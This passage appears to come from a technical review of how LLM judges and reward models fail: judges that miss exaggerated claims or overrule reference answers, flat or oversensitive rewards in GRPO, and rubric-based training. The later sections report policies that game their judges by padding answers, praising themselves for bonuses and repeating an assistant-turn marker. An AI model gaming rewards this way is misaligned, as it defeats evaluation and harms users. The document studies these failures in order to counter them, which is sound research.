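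On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best but still missed 44% of the exaggerations. Llama 4 Scout came close to giving the same verdict on every input.

The requirement that S be at least 0.90 lowers R. With the cut at 2.75, for example, an exaggeration that lowers a judge's grade from 4 to 3 doesn't change the verdict. Moving the cut to 3.5 would catch this edit but might let more harmless edits change verdicts too. Because R counts only the verdicts that change under this strict requirement, the judges may have lowered their grades for more of the edits than R shows. The problem is worse when a judge uses few grades, and GLM-4.7 Flash used so few that only two cuts were usable.

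All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The judges also graded each sentence separately, and a side-by-side comparison might reveal more of the exaggerations.

### Wider scope and stronger commitment

The judges reacted to wider scope more often than to stronger commitment, by 0.121 on average. The difference ranged from 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.222 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A bootstrap, which recalculates the average on many random resamples of the original sentences, gave an interval of 0.052 to 0.189.

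Sentence length does not seem to explain the result. The judges gave longer sentences slightly higher grades, and scope edits tended to lengthen sentences while commitment edits tended to shorten them. Length should therefore have made scope edits harder to catch than commitment edits.

The results for individual edits are less tidy than the averages:

| Edit | Type | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 0.445 |
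| Extending the claim to a neighboring field | Scope | 0.445 |
| Removing the conditions of the observation | Commitment | 0.379 |
| Presenting one observation as a general fact | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widening the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Commitment | 0.235 |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Commitment | 0.210 |

Removing the conditions counts as a commitment edit, but the judges caught it more often than two of the four scope edits. Arguably it also widens the claim, since a result that held only under certain conditions now seems to hold everywhere. Chen and colleagues report a somewhat better fit to the results when the seven edits are grouped into changes to explicit limits on the claim and changes to words like "may" and "substantially". The judges may therefore be weakest at noticing changes to small words that express certainty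 or degree.

The abstract also states that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and commitment in opposite directions, but the paper lists that experiment as not run. Chen and colleagues also did not test their prediction that combining several judges would raise S without raising R. They tested only overclaiming, so the results do not show how sensitive judges are to other problems, such as errors in code or harmful advice.

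### Judges that overrule the reference answer

Researchers can also change the correct verdict without editing the text the judge grades. Developers who test models on factual questions often give the judge a reference answer and ask whether the model's answer matches it. Replacing the reference should change the verdict.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on four sets of questions after replacing reference answers. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The researchers replaced the original reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, the name of an actor. The judge then had to accept the answer "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

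In the "random" version of the test, the false reference was another answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from the same dataset. On science questions, the judges did very well with the original references, but most did badly with the random ones. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted an answer when the reference was false. A perfect judge would score 100% and 0%, respectively.

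| Judge | Correct verdicts, original reference | Correct verdicts, false reference | Accepted answers that matched the false reference | Accepted true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

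Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to judges relying on their own knowledge, though the judges did so in different ways. Qwen2.5 72B accepted most true answers even when they contradicted the reference. GPT-4o seems to have rejected any answer that conflicted with either the reference or its own knowledge. Nearly every answer conflicted with one or the other, so GPT-4o behaved much like a judge that rejects everything, and it accepted answers that matched the reference no more often than answers that contradicted it.

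Judges' accuracy fell less when the false references were more believable. When GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong references for the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Judges also had less trouble with facts that change quickly, about which their own knowledge might be out of date.

In another version of the test, Lee and colleagues picked questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the new reference. In the results they plot for one dataset, judges were about as accurate with the new reference as with the original. The researchers take this as evidence that conflict with the judge's knowledge causes the failures. But the original reference also contradicted the judge's answer, and the judges still followed it about as well as the new one. Judges may overrule a reference only when they are confident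 it is wrong.

Overruling a reference answer is sometimes sensible. If the reference answer for Mowgli's enemy is an actor, it is probably a data error, and a careful human grader might question it too. Overruling does harm when the reference is right, or when the developer wants a different standard, as with questions about a fictional world.

Instructions helped only partly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost on the science questions when the reference was false:

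| Prompt | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Given examples with false references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Told to reason first, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Reasoning helped with plausible references but made random ones more damaging on three of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had appealed to its own knowledge of the subject.

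They describe the failure as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset, which is evidence against this. Training a model to reason also seems to help more than a prompt does. With random references on the science questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points and the ordinary version lost 49.3.

### Why agreement with labels can miss these failures

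Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with existing labels. GPT-4o's 98.5% accuracy with the original science references did not reveal the problem, because its own knowledge led to the same verdicts as the references.

Failures on rare cases also have little effect on a judge's agreement rate. If few pairs in the test set depend on recognizing exaggerated claims, a judge that guesses about them will score only slightly lower.

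Some label sets are also partly predictable from features that have nothing to do with the quality in question. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five public sets. The classifiers used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Four of the sets consist of response pairs, for which guessing would match half of the labels:

| Label set | Labels matched from surface features | Cohen's kappa |
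|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.10 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% | 0.35 |

A judge that agrees with 67% of the MT-Bench votes may therefore be responding only to length and formatting. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response is correct for 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench is the hardest of the four to predict this way, probably because its designers wrote each response in three styles and compared them in every combination.

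These figures are well below the agreement rates of good judges, so surface features cannot account for most of that agreement. Each classifier also learned from its own dataset's labels. Chen and colleagues could apply a classifier to a different dataset in only two cases, and its kappa was 0.16 and 0.11. Most of the cues were therefore specific to one dataset, and an LLM judge that never trained on that dataset would be unlikely to exploit them. The risk is greater for reward models and for judges fine-tuned on similar data.

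Some benchmarks that test whether a judge can find the cause of a failure have similar weaknesses. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) documents cues that could inflate a judge's score on three of them, and proposes four tests to detect the inflation.

Judges can also agree with people overall but have trouble with different cases than people do. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate 1,600 news summaries. They fitted one statistical model to the human ratings and another to the judges' ratings. Each statistical model predicts a rating from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion. A case counts as hard if the actual ratings are far from the predicted ones.

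People and LLM judges agreed moderately on the quality of the summaries (a correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all on which cases were hard (0.15). With only the larger judges and the expert human raters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for hardness. People and judges differed most on consistency, which is whether a summary agrees with its source. Of the consistency cases, 74.7% counted as hard for the judges and 50.8% for people.

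The statistical model gives each summary a single quality level for all four criteria, so a case can count as "hard" even when the judges rated it correctly. If a judge correctly rates a summary as fluent but false, its scores on both criteria will be far from the model's prediction, while a judge that merges its criteria will look more predictable.

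## Judge scores that go flat during reinforcement learning

GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt. It divides those differences by the rewards' standard deviation, which can turn even tiny differences into strong signals. When a judge's scores go flat, the policy can therefore get no signal or a misleading one.

### Four responses with nearly equal scores

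The table shows the two steps of GRPO's calculation for three groups of four responses:

| Rewards | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.0075, −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

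Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in the first group. In the second group, the first response leads by 0.01, which may be noise. After the division, this response gets the same push as the only correct answer in the third group. Without the division, its push would be 100 times weaker.

The harm depends on where the 0.01 comes from. Random noise favors different kinds of response on different prompts, so the training updates mostly cancel out and the main effect is slower learning. If the 0.01 comes from a consistent preference, such as one for longer responses, the updates add up and move the model toward that preference.

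### Why low reward variance slows learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a policy learns slowly when its likely responses all get similar rewards. The paper measures how much the rewards differ with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses the policy writes to the same prompt. Reward variance therefore depends on both the policy and the reward model.

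The reason is easiest to see in a simple policy that has one adjustable number for each possible response. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the gradient for response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the policy's responses have rewards between 0.50 and 0.51, and one excellent response, with a probability of 0.001, has a reward of 1. The ordinary responses have tiny gradients because their rewards are close to the average. The excellent one has a gradient of only about 0.0005 because the policy rarely writes it. If the policy instead had two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, each gradient would have a size of 0.25.

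A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small when the variance is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is therefore at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A variance 1,000 times lower makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The result applies to any measure of reward, including true quality. Because it sets only a minimum, high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

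A reward model can rank responses accurately and still give them nearly flat scores. Suppose a prompt has N possible responses, and one reward model ranks them all correctly but gives them almost identical scores. A second model gives the best response a score of 1 and all the others scores near 0, in reverse order of quality. The second model is right only about the N − 1 pairs that include the best response, out of N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its accuracy is 2/N, or 0.2% with 1,000 responses. Yet the policy can improve faster with the second model, because training moves the policy straight toward the best response, provided that the policy already writes it often enough.

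For similar reasons, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are both good, and one reward model gives a high score only to A while another gives a high score only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The second model is better for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A.

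These comparisons between reward models assume the simple policy described above, exact gradients and very small training steps. They also cover only how quickly the policy reaches a given improvement, so a less accurate reward model may still do more damage later. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Testing accurate reward models with low variance

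To test the theory, the researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold standard. They built five reward models from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM choosing the winner of each pair. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but separated responses less. The table shows five of the seven resulting sources of reward, all normalized to a common scale:

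| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with reduced separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

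The version of ArmoRM with reduced separation raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward under the trained models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so we can't tell from those models which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance has a separate effect comes mainly from the two versions of ArmoRM.

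The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. Halving every gap between rewards therefore halves each response's effect on the update. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would cancel that change, so an accurate reward model with small gaps would not necessarily slow training under GRPO. But the division cannot restore gaps erased by rounding or hidden by noise. The researchers repeated one of their other experiments with GRPO and concluded that the theory's implications hold there too, but that experiment compared different public reward models and did not isolate the effect of shrinking the gaps.

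### A larger probe with almost constant rewards

An evaluator's scores can go flat during training even if the evaluator did well on a fixed test set. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict whether GPT-4o would mark a rubric criterion as met. They used the probes' probabilities as rewards in GRPO, with four responses to each science question. For comparison, they used Qwen3-8B as an ordinary judge that writes a verdict on each criterion.

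The table compares three of the judges. Macro-F1 measures agreement with GPT-4o and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The next three columns describe the rewards at training step 800. The last column shows GPT-4o's average score for the trained policy on 100 new questions. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Mean reward | Standard deviation within groups | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 | Trained policy's score |
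|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o slightly better than the 1.7B probe on fixed responses but trained a worse policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's nearly constant rewards gave GRPO too little information to rank the responses.

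The evidence for this explanation is thin. The reward statistics come from eight groups per judge, or 32 responses, the size of one training batch. Each policy comes from one training run, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two probes' policies barely overlap (0.573–0.708 and 0.432–0.575).

The 8B probe's rewards also can't have been flat throughout training, since its policy improved from 0.232 to 0.506. They probably became flat as the policy learned what the probe rewards. By step 800, the probe gave the policy's responses an average of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave them about half marks. GPT-4o gave zero to one response in which the policy repeated the marker that introduces an assistant's turn. The flat scores therefore look like a symptom of over-optimization.

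If GRPO divided by the standard deviation in the usual way, the policy would still have received strong signals from differences in the fourth decimal place. That could be worse than no signal, but it is a different problem from the one Xie and colleagues describe.

More spread in the rewards did not always lead to a better policy. The written verdicts varied three times as much within groups as the 1.7B probe's rewards, but the policy trained on them scored lower, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

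The test-set figures also come from different probes than the ones that supplied the rewards. Xie and colleagues trained the probes for the fixed test on about 18,000 labels, but used only 3,766 to train those for reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier with more dimensions than training examples can usually fit its labels perfectly, which tends to push its probabilities toward 0 and 1. The smaller training set may therefore have contributed to the 8B probe's saturation.

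### Ties under different judging protocols

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured flat rewards across whole stretches of training. They used two statistics:

- **Tie rate:** the share of response pairs within a group that have the same reward, averaged over groups.
- **Uniform-group rate:** the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

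Suppose six of the eight responses to a prompt get a reward of 0.8, and the other two get 0.6 and 0. The six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, so the tie rate is 54%. GRPO can still learn from this group because the rewards are not all equal. The six tied responses each get an advantage of 0.47, and the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. The policy therefore learns to avoid the worst response, but it does not learn which of the six tied responses is best.

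Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. In the standard protocol, the judge considers one rubric criterion at a time, writes a critique and then answers true or false. The researchers changed one part of this protocol at a time. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons for each change.

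Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. The ratings produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B. Since ties fell with both judges, fewer ties alone cannot explain the better results.

The table shows four cases in which another change increased the number of ties. Each arrow runs from the standard protocol to the changed one, and the last column gives the policy's score on held-out questions from its training dataset.

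| Policy, judge and subject | Change | Tie rate | Uniform-group rate | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria judged at once | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.516 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria judged at once | 32.5% → 57.0% | 4.7% → 25.3% | 0.302 → 0.306 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | No critique | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.321 → 0.323 |
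| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | Critique after the verdict | 36.3% → 43.7% | 7.3% → 12.6% | 0.266 → 0.275 |

In the third case, the tie rate doubled and more than a third of the groups came to have the same score for every response, but surprisingly, the trained policy was no worse. This is possibly because a tie removes information without rewarding the worse response. If the remaining groups rank responses correctly, the policy can still learn, though it needs more prompts.

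Moving the critique after the verdict is an even clearer example. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, this raised the tie rate and the uniform-group rate in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet the trained policies had higher average scores in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it. A judge that gives its verdict first avoids this mistake, and more accurate verdicts could outweigh the additional ties.

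The tie statistics cover only the first 80 training steps of one run per setting, so the rates may have changed later. Many of the differences between policies are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. So although the study shows that tie rates predict the final policy poorly, ties could still be harmful.

### Different scores for equally good responses

Reward models with continuous scores rarely produce ties, so they can have the opposite problem of giving equally good responses different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues call such models "oversensitive". One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei, who won the women's doubles, scored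 −1.7 and −8.2. Juan Sebastián Cabal, a winner of the men's doubles, scored −15.4.

If a policy wrote these four answers, GRPO would calculate the following advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | −1.3 | 0.93 |
| Barbora Strýcová | −1.7 | 0.86 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | −8.2 | −0.27 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | −15.4 | −1.52 |

All four answers are correct, so the right update would be zero. Instead, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If the reward model tends to give famous names higher scores, training on many prompts will make the policy produce them more often.

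A reward model can be oversensitive even if it never ranks a worse response above a better one. Viswanathan and colleagues show this with a model in which quality comes in whole-number levels:

reward = s × quality + constant + bias

The bias is always smaller than s/2 in size, so it cannot reverse the order of two responses that differ in quality. But two responses of equal quality almost always get slightly different rewards. A policy can learn to exploit these differences if the bias correlates with some feature of the response, especially one that is easier to learn than quality.

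Ignoring small gaps between rewards only partly solves the problem. Suppose a developer treats two rewards as equal when they differ by less than a fraction ε of s, and the bias is spread evenly over its range. The chance of correctly separating two neighboring quality levels is then 1 − ε²/2, and the chance of correctly tying two equal responses is ε(2 − ε). With ε = 0.1, these are 99.5% and 19%. The highest average of the two is 83%, at ε = 2/3. If there are only two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them separates unequal responses and ties equal ones 100% of the time.

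### Choosing where to bin the scores

With real prompts, developers do not know where to put such a threshold. They could simply split each set of scores at the median, but this assumes that half of the responses are good. On the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, splitting at the median lowered Skywork V1's discrimination from 99.2% to 67.6%. Viswanathan and colleagues' grouping method instead puts two responses in the same group only if their true scores probably differ by less than a margin, which is 10 points for Skywork. It then replaces the scores with consecutive whole numbers, one for each group.

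Grouping also put some right and wrong answers in the same group. As a result, the share of prompts on which Skywork V1 scored every correct answer above every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5%.

Grouping answers can also make a remaining mistake worse. In the Wimbledon example, Cabal's score is 14.1 points below Djokovic's, so the two cannot share a group. If the other three answers formed one group, the rewards would be 2, 2, 2 and 1. GRPO would then give Cabal an advantage of −1.73, pushing the model in the wrong direction more strongly than before.

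The training experiments are more encouraging. In the hedging experiment described earlier, the policy answered a riddle with "casino" but gradually filled its answer with the word "possibly". With grouped rewards, it settled on a sensible answer and hedged much less. Clipping the most extreme rewards, a common alternative, worked well when 10% of the preference pairs favored hedging but failed badly when 20% did.

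With public reward models, grouping scores helped most where training on the original scores badly hurt performance. Policies trained on ArmoRM's original scores with the stronger KL penalty averaged 20.8% on a mathematics test, and those trained on grouped scores averaged 45.1%. The starting model had scored 47.2%, so grouping prevented most of the decline but produced no improvement. With Skywork V2 and the same penalty, policies averaged 51.6% with the original scores and 33.4% with grouped scores, because one of the three grouped runs collapsed. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute that collapse to a failure that also occurs with ungrouped rewards, in which the policy answers the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question.

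### Spread that follows quality

The two theories seem to give opposite advice, since one warns against too little variance and the other against unnecessary variance. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that what matters is the source of the variance. For responses to a single prompt, it has two parts:

reward variance = variance between quality levels + average variance within a quality level

The first part helps the policy learn which responses are better, and the second can only interfere with that learning. Suppose half of the responses are good and half are bad. One reward model scores every good response 1 and every bad one 0, which gives a variance of 0.25. A second model adds to these scores a bias that is uncorrelated with quality and has a variance of 1, so its total variance is 1.25. The second model therefore has five times the reward variance, the measure used in *What Makes a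 Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. But after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, the average gap between good and bad responses is 2.0 for the first model and only 0.9 for the second.

An experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* supports this distinction. The experiment used each of four public reward models to train several policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Of the four, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward. That increase did not lead to a higher true reward because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

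## Rubric judges that pass answers a stronger judge fails

Over-optimization can also happen when an LLM judge marks rubric criteria one by one. The judge may be passing criteria that the answers don't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. To separate these causes, researchers use a stronger judge to mark the same answers on criteria like those in the rubric and on criteria the policy never trained on.

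### Two judges on the same medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using rubrics with about 30 criteria per question. The training judge was Doubao-mini, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. After 300 steps of GRPO, the researchers tested the trained model on HealthBench with physician-written criteria that were not used in training. One criterion requires the answer to state an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

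Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger judge, both marked the test answers. DeepSeek agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician did (F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65). On 27.5% of roughly 8,000 criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answers and DeepSeek failed them. For three policies trained with different random seeds, the share was 46.2%, 44.3% and 44.1%.

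This rise does not necessarily mean that Doubao-lite became worse at telling met criteria from unmet ones. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates that treat each judge's average score as the share of criteria it passed:

| | Untrained | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite's score | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek's score | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek failed | 27.5% | 44.9% |
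| Share of DeepSeek's fails that Doubao-lite passed | 60% | 61% |
| Share of Doubao-lite's passes that DeepSeek failed | 35% | 64% |

Doubao-lite passed about 60% of the criteria that DeepSeek failed, both before and after training, so its ability to tell good answers from bad seems to have changed little. But the trained model failed many more criteria, so a larger share of Doubao-lite's passes were wrong. Similarly, when a disease becomes rarer, a larger share of a medical test's positive results are false even if the test is unchanged. A developer who checks a judge only on the untrained model's answers will therefore trust its passes too much after training.

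### Scores that move in opposite directions

If a judge passes 95% of met criteria and 60% of unmet ones, its average score must fall whenever fewer criteria are met. Constant error rates therefore cannot easily explain a score that rises while true quality falls, which is what Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a difficult part of HealthBench.

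The policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Over the run, the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini probably began to pass a larger share of the unmet criteria. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini judges some criteria much more reliably than others, and the policy improved on the reliably judged criteria while getting worse on the rest.

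A policy can learn to exploit a judge that does not change. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed bonus to a judge's reward whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. The policy learned this by step 68 in one setting but not until step 478 in another. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common among good answers, probably because training for quality also made the feature more common.

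*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion counts every time. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Dropping about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science policy's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. *RubricArmor* repairs rubrics before training, so developers could combine it with dropout.

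### Higher coverage, worse answers

Judge error is only part of the problem in the medical study. DeepSeek also scored the answers on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. This score, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the physician criteria held out from training, called appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek graded the same answers both times, so the difference comes from what the criteria measure.

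After training, the policy wrote answers about four times as long as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt. One criterion is that the referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers also asked two judges to compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed completely about science.

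A weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed essential point by meeting several easy criteria. To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recalculated the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

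### Grouping criteria into protocols

The proposed remedy is a protocol-level rubric. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes an error, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail that stage regardless of what else it contains.

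One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, so missing a criterion with a weight of 10 would normally lower the reward by 4%. In the protocol-level version, the group of criteria about recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59, so an answer that doesn't recommend urgent evaluation loses 25% of the reward.

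The researchers compared this remedy with several alternatives, scoring all of them with DeepSeek:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
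| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness and gave the highest coverage. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered almost as much, so most of the benefit came from no longer adding up separate criteria. Shorter answers alone made little difference.

Grouping the criteria may not be essential, because a judge that gave one overall score based on the whole rubric did about as well. Merging all the criteria into a single pass/fail verdict also gave similar appropriateness, but coverage was lower, and in about two thirds of the GRPO groups every answer received the same reward. With grouped criteria, the groups' weights are still added together, so a policy can still gain by adding material, and the answers remained three times as long as the untrained model's.

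In medicine, supervised fine-tuning did better than training with any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same model to imitate existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with protocol-level rubrics. Mild selection by rubric score therefore did no visible harm here, whereas long training against the score did. Fine-tuning reduced performance elsewhere, including a 5.7-point drop on a medical exam where protocol-level training lost almost nothing.

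### Criteria that reward adding material

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at what judges get wrong and what rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly passed and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

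| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise with GPT-4o-mini could have happened even if the judge's error rates stayed the same, because mistakes make up more of the new passes as a policy runs out of real improvements. The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake about one seventh as often.

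Part of the problem remained even with a stronger judge. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, panel models that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

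Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics give too much credit for added material and penalize errors too little. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria into two main types. Presence-based criteria require the answer to contain something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as false statements or invented rules.

| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
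|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The small decline for absence-based criteria came from those that forbid particular content, where the score fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. The score on criteria that require factual correctness rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%. HealthBench is more balanced, with 22.5% of its weight on absence-based criteria. The same policy's HealthBench score rose from 40.6% to 49.3% on presence-based criteria and stayed at about 71% on absence-based ones.

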